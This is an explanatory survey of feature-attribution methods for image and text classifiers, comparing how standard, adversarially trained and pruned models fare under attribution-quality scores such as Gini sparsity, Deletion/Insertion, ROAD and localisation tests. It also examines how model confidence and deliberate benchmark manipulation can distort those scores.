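# Comparing feature attributions across standard, adversarially trained and pruned models

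## Feature attributions and the three training procedures

A feature attribution gives each part of a machine-learning model's input a score that estimates how much that part contributed to the output. For an image classifier, the parts are pixels, and researchers usually draw the scores as a heatmap over the image, called an attribution map or saliency map. Developers use these maps to debug networks. In fields such as medical imaging and driving, they also hope the maps will let people check whether a prediction is based on sensible evidence.

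An attribution map depends on both the method that computes it and how the model was trained. Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Smaller is Better* with a single American traffic sign. They compared classifiers produced by standard training, adversarial training (which trains the network on deliberately perturbed images) and pruning (which removes some of the network's weights). The same attribution method, applied to the same sign, gives a different map for each classifier. Suwal and colleagues find the pruned models' maps the easiest to read. It is harder to establish whether those maps are better, because a readable map may still misrepresent the classifier, and a speckled map may be accurate if the classifier responds to scattered pixels.

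### How attribution methods compute a map

A classifier maps an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ to a score $F(x)$ for one class. An attribution method returns a vector $\phi(x) = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d)$, where $\phi_i$ is the importance of feature $i$ to that score. The vector is specific to one prediction by one model.

For a linear model the weights themselves are a natural measure of importance. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, carried this over to deep networks, whose score is far from linear overall but close to linear in the immediate neighbourhood of any one image. The slope of that local approximation is the gradient, and later papers call the method Vanilla Gradient:

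$$\phi_i^{\mathrm{VG}}(x) = \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient of the class score with respect to feature $i$ measures how much the score would change if that feature changed by a tiny amount. Simonyan and colleagues plotted the gradient's absolute value, and for colour images they kept only the largest value across each pixel's three colour channels.

The gradient has a blind spot, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show with a function of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The function climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so Vanilla Gradient gives $x$ no credit at all, although $x$ is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients,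 starts from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information (a black image, say) and collects gradients along the straight line from there to the real input:

$$\phi_i^{\mathrm{IG}}(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Each feature's score is its distance from the baseline multiplied by the average gradient along the path. In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the score of $x$ is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, the full increase in the output. This illustrates completeness, the general property that the scores of all features add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral.

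The calculation is easy to follow for a linear model with two features, $F(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and a baseline of $(0, 0)$. The gradient with respect to $x_i$ is $w_i$ everywhere on the path, so the integral is $w_i$ and the feature's attribution is $w_i x_i$. With weights $(2, -1)$ and input $(3, 4)$, the score is 2 and the attribution is $(6, -4)$, which sums to 2 as completeness requires. A second model with weights $(\tfrac{2}{3}, 0)$ gives the same score for this input, but its attribution is $(2, 0)$. The second map is simpler, and most people would find it easier to read, but both maps are exactly right about their own models.

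SmoothGrad deals with a different weakness. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, tracked the gradient at one pixel while moving from an image to a second image that a person could not tell from the first. The gradient fluctuated sharply along the way, which suggested that its value at any single point means little. They therefore averaged:

$$\phi_i^{\mathrm{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F(x + \eta_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \eta_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

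SmoothGrad averages the Vanilla Gradient maps of $n$ noisy copies of the input. For the linear model above, it gives the same map as Vanilla Gradient because the gradient is the same at every input. Smilkov and colleagues compared settings by eye and found that noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range gave the most legible maps, and that using more than 50 copies changed little. They left open whether the speckle that averaging removes is a superficial artefact or accurately reflects how the network classifies.

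Grad-CAM works on a coarser scale. A convolutional network passes an image through layers of small pattern detectors, each of which produces a grid, called a feature map, showing where its pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map in the last convolutional layer and averages it over the grid to get one weight per map. It then adds up the weighted maps and discards any negative values. For VGG, a widely used image network, the result is a 14 by 14 grid, which the user enlarges to the size of the image. The enlarged grid shows roughly where the evidence for the class is, but it cannot pick out single pixels.

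Perturbation methods alter the input and measure how the output changes, without using gradients. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), divides an image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them and records the classifier's output each time. It then fits a small linear model to those outputs, giving more influence to the samples closest to the original, and uses the model's weights as the attribution. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) multiplies the image by many random masks and scores each pixel by the average class score over the masks that leave it visible. The masks cover smooth regions rather than isolated pixels, partly because scattered single-pixel changes can by themselves sharply change a network's output. Perturbation methods need many passes through the network for every map. Gradient methods need much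 less computation, but as Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Explainability*, they do not directly measure the effect of changing a feature.

### Standard training, adversarial training and pruning

Standard training, which papers also call natural or vanilla training, looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss on unmodified data:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x, y) \sim \mathcal{D}} \big[ L(\theta, x, y) \big]$$

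Here $y$ is the correct label and $L$ is a penalty for predicting it badly. The objective does not directly constrain how the network behaves on inputs very close to a training image. Standard models are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that the network misclassifies after changes too small for a person to notice.

Adversarial training puts the alteration inside the objective. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, it reads:

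$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x, y) \sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximisation finds the perturbation $\delta$ that most increases the current network's loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under that perturbation. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the perturbations the attacker may use. Mądry and colleagues used the $\ell_\infty$ norm, under which $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$ means that each feature may change by at most $\varepsilon$, though all of them may change at once. An $\ell_2$ budget instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. Interpreting a value of $\varepsilon$ therefore requires knowing both the norm and the scale of the pixel values.

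No formula solves the inner problem for a deep network, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent. Starting from the image or a random point near it, they repeat the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x + \mathcal{S}} \big( x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}( \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y) ) \big)$$

which moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss and then, through the projection $\Pi$, pulls the result back inside the budget. The fast gradient sign method is the cheap version, with a single step of size $\varepsilon$. Mądry and colleagues had a practical reason to trust the longer procedure. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around the same test image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as a sign that no other attack based on gradients would do much better, while granting that isolated, worse perturbations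 could exist.

A network that keeps its predictions under such perturbations is a robust model. How robust it is depends on the budget, and adversarial training can use very different budgets. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) used an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 for two datasets of small images and one about 25 times smaller, 1/255, for a third dataset of larger photographs.

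Pruning changes the network by setting some of its weights to zero. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (Cheng, Zhang and Shi, 2023) describes it as minimising the standard loss while keeping at most $k$ weights nonzero. For small and medium networks, pruning methods usually multiply the weights $W$ by a mask $M$ of zeros and ones, so that the network runs on $W \odot M$. The share of zeros is the weight sparsity.

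Unstructured pruning removes individual weights regardless of position, often those with the smallest magnitude. Structured pruning removes whole filters, channels or neurons, which leaves a smaller, regularly shaped network that runs faster on ordinary hardware. But structured pruning typically performs worse than unstructured pruning at equal weight sparsity, according to *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023).

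Pruning methods also differ in which weights they rank together. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020) describes methods that compare weights only within a layer and remove a fixed fraction from each layer. Global pruning ranks all the network's weights together, so one layer may lose most of its weights while another loses almost none. It is better understood as unstructured pruning with a network-wide ranking, since it removes individual weights, though Suwal and colleagues treat it as a third type beside unstructured and structured pruning.

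The timing of pruning matters more for attributions than these labels suggest. Researchers can prune before training, by choosing a mask for the randomly initialised network and training only the weights that remain. They can also train the full network first, prune it, and then either stop or fine-tune, which means continuing to train the surviving weights with the mask fixed. Some instead rewind the surviving weights to an earlier stage of training, or give them new random values, and then train again. A network that is pruned after training and not trained further keeps the surviving weights unchanged, so any change in its attribution map comes from the deletion. In a fine-tuned network, the extra training also affects the map, and a network pruned before training has gone through a different training run.

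Sparse weights also don't guarantee a sparse attribution map. Deleting a weight in the two-feature linear model deletes a feature, but each pixel in a deep network affects the output through many weights, so removing a fifth of the weights doesn't necessarily disconnect any pixel from the output.

### What people mean by a better map

Nobody has a correct map to compare with, and Nielsen and colleagues found no consensus on how to evaluate the maps that methods produce. The literature uses "quality" for at least four properties:

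- Map sparsity: the map concentrates its total on few features.
- Faithfulness: the map reflects what the model actually used for its prediction.
- Stability: the map changes little when the input changes slightly and the prediction stays the same (input-side), or changes little relative to the change in the model's outputs (output-side).
- Localisation: the map's highest values fall on the object that people annotated.

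Faithfulness and localisation can conflict. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that detects cows by the grass around them. A faithful map would highlight the grass and so get a lower localisation score. Sparsity and stability are even weaker evidence of accuracy, since a useless method that highlighted the central pixel of every image would score perfectly on map sparsity and input-side stability. Both are desirable once a map is faithful, but they cannot replace faithfulness, which Suwal and colleagues also rank as the most important of their measures.

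### Comparing methods and comparing models

Finding the attribution method that works best on a given model is easy to confuse with finding which of several models yields better maps under a given method. Bhusal and colleagues observe that most work on noisy maps has gone into new attribution algorithms, with less attention to the effect of the training procedure. An early hint that training matters came in 2017, when Smilkov and colleagues found that adding random noise to the training images made the maps cleaner and added to the improvement from SmoothGrad.

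Findings from comparing attribution methods on one model do not carry over to comparing attributions across models. When the model is fixed, every method has to describe the same function. Even then, Sundararajan and colleagues reported that every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish between artefacts of altering an image, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving attribution method. Comparing models is harder still, because the model's behaviour varies along with the attribution map.

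Vanilla Gradient and Integrated Gradients depend only on the function that a network computes, whatever weights implement it. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance. If three traffic-sign classifiers give different maps under either method, they are computing different functions, and no single map is correct for all three. Calling the pruned model's map "better" could mean that it describes its model more accurately, or that pruning produced a model whose behaviour is easier to show in a map.

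The difference matters in practice. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME attributed one of its predictions to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The attribution was useful because it looked so unreasonable, which revealed that the classifier had learned the quirks of its dataset. If the classifier had still depended on those words, a more sensible-looking attribution would have been worse because it would have hidden that dependence.

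## How attribution quality is scored, and how the model itself moves the score

Most claims that a training procedure improves attribution maps rest on a numerical score, averaged over a set of test inputs and compared between models. Every common score depends on some property of the model as well as on the quality of the maps, which the comparison doesn't account for. Two models can therefore get different scores even when their maps rank the features in the same order. Such a property is a confound because it changes the score without changing the quality of the maps. The best-documented confound is confidence, the probability that a classifier assigns to its predicted class, but it does not affect every score.

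### Map sparsity: the Gini index

Economists use the Gini index to measure how unequally a population shares its income. For an attribution map, it measures how unequally the features share the map's total. Bhusal and colleagues take the absolute value of each of the $d$ attributions and sort them from smallest to largest. If $\phi_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest value and $\|\phi\|_1$ is the sum of all of them, the index is

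$$G(\phi) = 1 - 2 \sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{\phi_{(k)}}{\|\phi\|_1} \cdot \frac{d - k + 0.5}{d}$$

Suwal and colleagues use the same formula. Its first fraction is a feature's share of the total attribution, and its second is a weight that is close to 1 for the smallest attribution and close to 0 for the largest. A map that concentrates attribution on a few features therefore has a small sum and a high index.

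With four features the weights are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125. The map (1, 1, 1, 1) gives every feature a share of 0.25, so the sum is 0.5 and the index is 0. For (1, 1, 2, 6) the sum is 0.3 and the index is 0.4. For (0, 0, 0, 1) the sum is 0.125 and the index is 0.75, which is the maximum for four features. With $d$ features the maximum is $1 - 1/d$. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels that is about 0.999, so the limit only matters for maps with very few features.

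Multiplying a whole map by a constant leaves the index unchanged, so a model with uniformly smaller gradients is at no disadvantage. But the index depends on the gaps between attributions. The maps (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 2, 3, 94) rank the features identically but score 0.25 and 0.70. Squaring every value in the first map raises its index to 0.42, although squaring adds no information about the model.

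A sparse map can also be wrong. The earlier linear models with weights $(2, -1)$ and $(\tfrac{2}{3}, 0)$ have attributions $(6, -4)$ and $(2, 0)$ for the input $(3, 4)$. Their Gini indices are 0.1 and 0.5, although both maps describe their models exactly. If the map $(2, 0)$ were used to explain the first model, it would still score 0.5, but it would omit a feature that lowered the output by 4. A higher index after adversarial training or pruning therefore shows only that the attributions are more unevenly distributed across pixels. The model may also depend on fewer pixels, but the index alone is not enough to establish that.

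### Input-side and output-side stability

To measure input-side stability, Bhusal and colleagues add random noise to an image without changing the model's prediction, then compute attribution maps for the clean and noisy images. They compare the two maps using the structural similarity index, a standard measure from image processing. The index compares the average brightness, contrast and pattern of two images window by window, and equals 1 when the images are identical.

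This score depends largely on how fast a model's gradient changes from one input to the next. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so its Vanilla Gradient map never changes and its structural similarity is always 1. Gradient change is a legitimate thing to measure, but two less desirable factors also affect the score. First, sparse maps have an advantage because most of their windows are nearly blank in both pictures, and two blank windows count as a match. Second, the score only uses noise that leaves the prediction unchanged. This excludes more noise patterns for a fragile network than for a robust one, and the patterns that remain are probably those that disturbed the fragile network least.

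For output-side stability, Bhusal and colleagues use a measure called Relative Output Stability:

$$\mathrm{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\| \dfrac{\phi(x) - \phi(x')}{\phi(x)} \right\|}{\max\big( \| z(x) - z(x') \|, \; \epsilon_{\min} \big)}$$

Here $z$ is the logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities, and $x'$ ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted class. The numerator is the pixel-by-pixel relative change in the map. The denominator is the change in the logits, with a small floor $\epsilon_{\min}$ to prevent division by values near zero. Lower values are better.

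Under this formula, a model with flatter outputs scores worse for that reason alone. Suppose one network's logits are half of another's on every input. The two networks always predict the same class, and the first network's Vanilla Gradient and Integrated Gradients maps are half the second's, with the same ranking of features and the same Gini index. Dividing each change by the original attribution cancels the factor of one half in the numerator, but the denominator is still halved, so the network with the smaller logits gets twice the Relative Output Stability, as long as the changes in its logits stay above the floor.

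Sparse maps are at a disadvantage too. If the map (6, 4) changes to (6.1, 4.1), the numerator is about 0.03. If (9.9, 0.1) changes by the same amounts, to (10, 0.2), the numerator is about 1, because the small attribution has doubled. A sparse map has many near-zero pixels where such large relative changes can occur.

These points are deduced from the definitions, not from experiments, but they affect how the experiments should be read. Adversarial training penalises large changes in the output and tends to make maps sparser. Both effects would worsen Relative Output Stability, while sparsity would improve structural similarity. Bhusal and colleagues report this combination for adversarially trained networks and interpret it as a trade-off between two kinds of stability, but some of the trade-off could come from the formulas. Relative Output Stability deliberately divides by the change in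 output to expose maps that change while the output hardly does. A user who cares about that will accept the penalty for flat outputs. However, the score alone does not show whether the maps have become more erratic or the outputs steadier.

### Deletion and Insertion

Removal tests measure whether the highlighted pixels matter to the model, which sparsity and stability do not. They work by deleting features in order of attribution and recording how the output changes. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two of the most widely used tests, Deletion and Insertion, together with their RISE method.

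Deletion starts from the complete image and removes the highest-ranked pixels first, usually by setting them to a fixed value such as zero. After each step the tester records the probability of the class in question, and the score is the area under the resulting curve. If the map ranks the important pixels first, the probability falls quickly and the area is small, so a lower score is better. Insertion starts from a blank image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so the probability should rise quickly and a higher score is better. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it as an advantage that these tests need only the model, whereas localisation scores need human annotations.

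For comparisons between models, that reliance on the model's own output is a weakness. The Deletion curve begins at $f(x)$, the model's output for the unaltered image, as the formal definition in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) makes explicit. Imagine two models whose maps rank the pixels identically. One starts with a confidence of 0.9 and the other with 0.5, and in both cases the probability falls in a straight line to zero as the pixels disappear. The areas are triangles:

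$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.9 = 0.45 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.5 = 0.25$$

Lower is better for Deletion, so the less confident model appears to have the better map. If the probability rises in a straight line during Insertion, the areas are again 0.45 and 0.25. But higher is better for Insertion, so the more confident model now appears to have the better map, although the maps affected neither result.

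Summarising the same deletion curve differently can reverse the bias. Some researchers report the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the average drop from the starting value, instead of the area under the curve. In the example, the average drops are also 0.45 and 0.25, but a larger drop is better, so the more confident model now scores higher.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, also argue that deleting pixels step by step is unsuitable for comparing models, because a change in a model's calibration, meaning how closely its confidence matches its accuracy, can by itself alter the score.

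Equal confidence would not make the scores comparable either. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) uses toy models to show that a model's inner mechanism determines the highest and lowest AOPC that any attribution can reach. For example, two models might each have four features and start with an output of 1. The first outputs 1 only if all four features are present, so deleting any feature takes its output to 0, and its Deletion area is 0.125. The second outputs 1 if at least one feature is present, so its output stays at 1 until the last feature is deleted, and its Deletion area is 0.875. The four features are equally important in both models, so every ranking is correct, and the sevenfold difference in scores comes entirely from the models.

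This matters when comparing training procedures because adversarial training or pruning could change how much redundant evidence a network uses. The Deletion score could then fall because the network changed, even if the attribution map describes it no better.

The value that replaces the deleted pixels also affects the result. *Back to the Baseline*, a 2025 paper, evaluated Insertion on 14,000 maps from a standard image network with 11 different replacement values. The ranking of attribution methods was much more stable than under Deletion, where it depended heavily on the chosen value. The paper still describes Insertion as unreliable too, because the partly blank images are unlike anything in the training data. Comparing networks adds a further problem, since a grey square may disturb one network more than another.

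### ROAD

ROAD (Remove and Debias) changes both how the tester removes pixels and what they record. Suwal et al. and Bhusal et al. both use it to measure faithfulness.

ROAD replaces removed pixels by noisy linear imputation. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little random noise, and where the neighbours are also missing, it solves for all the missing values together. The result looks like a blurred patch of the image, which is closer to what the network saw in training than a block of grey. Imputation also makes the outline of the removed region harder to see, which matters because the outline can reveal the class. Hesse and colleagues point out that deleting pixels according to the image's content can add shape information. For example, removing exactly the pixels of a bird leaves a bird-shaped hole.

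After each round of removal, ROAD records the network's accuracy over the test set, whereas Deletion records a probability. A steeper fall means that the map has found more important pixels. Using accuracy removes one form of the confidence problem, the effect of the logits' scale. Suppose a classifier with two classes favours the correct one by a margin of 4 logits, and each removed patch lowers the margin by 1. A second classifier halves every logit, so it starts with a margin of 2 and loses 0.5 per patch. Their initial confidences are 0.98 and 0.88, but both reach a tie after four patches, so their accuracy curves are identical.

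Accuracy is insensitive to the scale of the logits, but it still depends on how much evidence a model can lose before its prediction changes. A third classifier that starts with a margin of 2 and loses 1 per patch reaches a tie after two patches. Its accuracy falls sooner, so its map appears more faithful, although it ranks the patches in the same order as the other two.

The same limit applies to a recent variation on Deletion and Insertion for language models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of the tokens (word fragments) at each of 20 steps and records how often the prediction flips. The score no longer uses the probability itself, but if a model starts close to the boundary between two classes, its prediction will still flip early, however good its attributions are.

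Models that perform almost equally well on intact images can still differ in how well they tolerate missing pixels. Hesse and colleagues tested this on ImageNet photographs by blanking out the one patch in each image whose loss hurt accuracy most. A standard ResNet-50 image classifier then classified 41.9% of the images correctly. After they fine-tuned it on images with randomly placed blank patches, the figure rose to 54.0%, while accuracy on intact images changed little, from 76.1% to 76.9%. ROAD's imputation should reduce the effect of missing pixels compared with blank patches, but it may not do so equally for standard, adversarially trained and pruned networks.

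The score also depends on how researchers summarise the ROAD curve. Bhusal and colleagues use an AOPC, the average drop from the curve's starting value. A network that starts with lower accuracy can drop less, which would repeat the confidence problem across the whole test set. They avoid this by using only images that all the compared networks classify correctly, so every accuracy curve starts at 100%. However, their formula measures the drop in "the model output". If that means a probability rather than accuracy, the score again depends on starting confidence and favours the more confident network.

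### Localisation scores

Localisation scores compare the map with a hand-drawn box around the main object. The Pointing Game counts a map as correct if its single highest pixel lies inside the box. Weakly supervised localisation is stricter. The tester keeps the part of the map above some threshold, draws a box around it and divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. The map passes if this ratio exceeds 0.5.

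Neither score uses the model's output, so confidence doesn't affect them directly, but the shape of the map does. If a map highlights a square of 40 by 40 pixels inside an annotated square of 100 by 100, it passes the Pointing Game but fails the localisation test, because the ratio is only $1600 / 10000 = 0.16$. A model that recognises a dog by its face alone could produce such a map, and the map would correctly show what the model used. In a noisy map, a single stray pixel can decide the result of the Pointing Game.

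Both scores assume that the model should base its prediction on the annotated object. Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) state this assumption openly in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*. An accurate map of the cow classifier that relies on grass would tend to fail both tests. The position of objects in photographs also complicates scoring. Nourelahi and colleagues cite an earlier result that a simple Gaussian blob, which does not depend on the network, achieves about 52% on weakly supervised localisation for ImageNet. They therefore discarded images in which the box covered more than half of the picture from their own tests.

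### Twelve image networks under four scores

Nourelahi and colleagues used these ideas to test whether robust networks have better attribution maps. They took five convolutional architectures (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and MobileNet-v2) and compared a standard version of each with an adversarially trained one. They also included two ResNet-50 networks trained with AdvProp, which uses both ordinary and adversarial images, for a total of 12 networks.

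Their nine attribution methods fall into three groups:

- Gradient-based: Vanilla Gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which estimates a pixel's contribution by averaging over many combinations of present and absent pixels.
- Based on class activation maps: Grad-CAM and its predecessor CAM, which does not work on AlexNet or MobileNet.
- Perturbation-based: LIME, RISE, Meaningful Perturbation and Extremal Perturbation. The last two search for a mask over the image that has the greatest effect on the class score.

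The main comparison used 2,000 ImageNet photographs per architecture, all classified correctly by both the standard and the robust version. The settings of the perturbation methods were tuned separately for each network. Meaningful Perturbation worked best with 400 or 500 optimisation steps on the standard networks but with only 10 on every robust one. Using the default of 500 steps throughout would therefore put the robust networks at a disadvantage.

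The robust networks were much less confident than the standard ones, even on images that they classified correctly. The standard networks' confidence was about 1.8 times as high on average. The table gives each network's confidence and its Deletion and Insertion scores, averaged over attribution methods. The standard network's value is before the arrow and the robust network's is after it.

| Architecture | Confidence | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
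|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.79 → 0.41 | 0.074 → 0.030 | 0.582 → 0.333 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.78 → 0.49 | 0.073 → 0.051 | 0.632 → 0.428 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.89 → 0.56 | 0.108 → 0.057 | 0.727 → 0.496 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.90 → 0.66 | 0.135 → 0.054 | 0.780 → 0.579 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 0.87 → 0.41 | 0.086 → 0.034 | 0.611 → 0.338 |

The robust networks' maps score better than the standard networks' on Deletion but worse on Insertion. This holds for all 43 combinations of architecture and method in the detailed results. The robust AlexNet is the extreme case, with the best Deletion score of all 12 networks and the worst score on Insertion and both localisation tests.

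Nourelahi and colleagues suspected that a network's confidence affects the scores, and tested this with rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities put a set of items in the same order. The correlation between average confidence and average Deletion score was 0.88 across networks, and the correlation between confidence and Deletion score was 0.78 across individual images. They also show a photograph of a pay phone for which the standard and robust GoogLeNets have very similar CAM maps. The robust network's map still scores better on Deletion, while the standard network's map scores better on Insertion.

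A correlation across ten networks, half of them standard and half robust, cannot by itself show that confidence is the cause, since the two halves differ in many other ways. In the AdvProp networks, the scores follow confidence rather than robustness. These networks classified more than 69% of adversarial images correctly, compared with 36% for the adversarially trained ResNet-50, but their confidence was 0.90 and 0.91, about the same as the standard ResNet-50's. If robustness lowered Deletion scores, theirs should have been low, but they were 0.112 and 0.121, slightly worse than the standard network's 0.108 and about twice the adversarially trained network's 0.057. Their Insertion scores, 0.778 and 0.796, were also close to the standard network's and far from the adversarially trained network's.

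A rough check is to divide the average scores in the table by each network's confidence. For Insertion, this reverses the order and puts the robust version ahead for all five architectures, though only barely for DenseNet-161. For Deletion, it narrows the gap but leaves the robust version ahead for every architecture except GoogLeNet. This correction is crude because it ignores redundant evidence and tolerance of grey pixels, and it doesn't prove that robust networks have better maps. But it suggests that the two scores conflict mainly because their curves start or end at different heights.

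Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using Insertion and Deletion on models whose confidence distributions differ, but they recommend the AdvProp ResNet-50 trained with one-step attacks as the best all-round network partly because of its high Insertion score. A high score would be expected from its confidence of 0.91. The network's average score ranks seventh out of 12 in each of the two localisation tests.

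The localisation scores don't depend on the model's confidence, so they need to be read differently. Robust networks scored significantly higher than standard ones with gradient-based methods. On the Pointing Game, Vanilla Gradient rose from 64.5% to 86.2% for ResNet-50 and from 66.2% to 86.0% for DenseNet-161. Nourelahi and colleagues found no significant difference with the other two groups of methods. Grad-CAM, for example, scored 91.95% on both the standard and the robust ResNet-50. Gradient-based methods didn't always improve, though. On AlexNet, the weakly supervised localisation score for Integrated Gradients fell from 43.9% to 36.7%.

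If adversarial training had made the networks rely more on the object and less on the background, the scores for Grad-CAM and the perturbation methods should have risen too. Grad-CAM had little room to improve on the Pointing Game, but it had plenty on the stricter localisation test, where its score for ResNet-50 rose only from 66.1% to 67.2%. More likely, adversarial training removes noise from the gradient, so that gradient maps show what the coarser methods already showed for the standard network. That would help people who use gradient maps, but it would not mean that the robust network bases its predictions on better evidence.

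Localisation and removal tests also seem to measure unrelated things. The Pointing Game and weakly supervised localisation had a rank correlation of 0.82, but their correlations with the removal tests, Deletion and Insertion, were between −0.10 and 0.18. A training procedure that improves one kind of score may therefore not improve the other, so a study that reports only one kind is incomplete.

### Raising a faithfulness score without changing the model's predictions

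In the image-network experiments, the confound was a side effect of training. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) shows how far someone can shift faithfulness scores on purpose. The paper uses text classifiers and two scores from ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of language models. An explanation $\hat e$ is the 10% of tokens with the highest attributions, and $\hat y$ is the predicted label.

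$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(\hat y \mid x) - f(\hat y \mid x \setminus \hat e)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(\hat y \mid \hat e) - f(\hat y \mid x)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in confidence when the explanation's tokens are removed, and sufficiency is the change in confidence when only those tokens remain. Higher is better for both. Because confidence lies between 0 and 1, a model with confidence $c$ on the full text can score at most $c$ on comprehensiveness and $1 - c$ on sufficiency. The confidence confound is therefore built into the limits of both scores. For example, a model with a confidence of 0.9 can reach 0.9 on comprehensiveness but only 0.1 on sufficiency, while one with a confidence of 0.5 can reach 0.5 on each.

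A text with a tenth of its words missing, or with only a tenth remaining, looks nothing like a normal document, and Hsia and colleagues exploited this. They left the original classifier unchanged and trained a second network, a detector, to classify each input as a complete text, an explanation on its own or a text with its explanation removed. The combined system passes complete texts to the original classifier. For the label concerned, it returns a confidence of 1 when the detector identifies an explanation on its own and 0 when the detector identifies a text without its explanation.

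On a set of film reviews, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for attributions based on the language model's attention weights, from 0.26 to 0.83 for Integrated Gradients, and from 0.38 to 0.82 for LIME. The classifier's F1 score, which measures how well it labels the reviews, stayed at 92.4. On complete texts, the system gave essentially the same predictions and attributions as before. The detector did make mistakes, which lowered F1 by up to 1.5 points on two other datasets.

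Adding the detector raised comprehensiveness from 0.01 to 0.65 even when Hsia and colleagues highlighted words at random, without consulting the classifier. LIME scored only 0.38 on the unmodified classifier, so anyone who compared the two systems by this score would conclude that random words explain the one with the detector better than LIME explains the one without it.

The trick works because comprehensiveness, like Deletion and Insertion, depends on how a model behaves on inputs with parts removed, and ordinary accuracy puts almost no constraint on that behaviour. In a milder, unintended case, Hesse and colleagues' fine-tuning of a ResNet-50 hardly changed its accuracy on intact photographs but greatly changed its response to missing patches. Adversarial training exposes a network to unusual inputs and pruning alters its weights, so either could unintentionally shift the scores in a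 similar way. Nobody suggests that either method plants such a detector in a network, and the size of the gains from the deliberate trick is little guide to the size of accidental ones.

EVAL-X, another set of scores that Hsia and colleagues examined, uses an independent evaluator trained on randomly masked texts so that it can cope with missing words. It checks whether this evaluator can recover the correct label from the explanation alone, and is meant to catch explanations that merely encode the classifier's answer. Hsia and colleagues got past it with word counts. For each review, they took the classifier's predicted label and picked the words that occur most disproportionately often under that label in the training data, ignoring everything else about how the classifier works. The evaluator was right 83.7% of the time with ten such words per review and 92.4% with 100, almost matching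 the classifier's own accuracy of 92.5%. Their criterion for detecting a fake was a drop of more than ten percentage points, so these explanations passed.

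## Protocols for comparing attributions across models

Removal tests can make comparisons between models misleading because networks react differently to images with missing parts and because the scores depend on the model's outputs. The protocols below address one or both problems, but most do so by changing the model or the data.

### ROAR: retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). The tester computes an attribution map for every training and test image and replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour. They then train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images, with lower accuracy indicating a better map. The tester repeats this at several levels of removal, with five training runs at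 each level.

The case for retraining rests on an experiment in which Hooker and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs at random. A ResNet-50 trained on intact images fell from 76.68% accuracy to 0.5%, but networks trained on the altered images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to classify the images, and most of the original fall came from the images' unfamiliar appearance.

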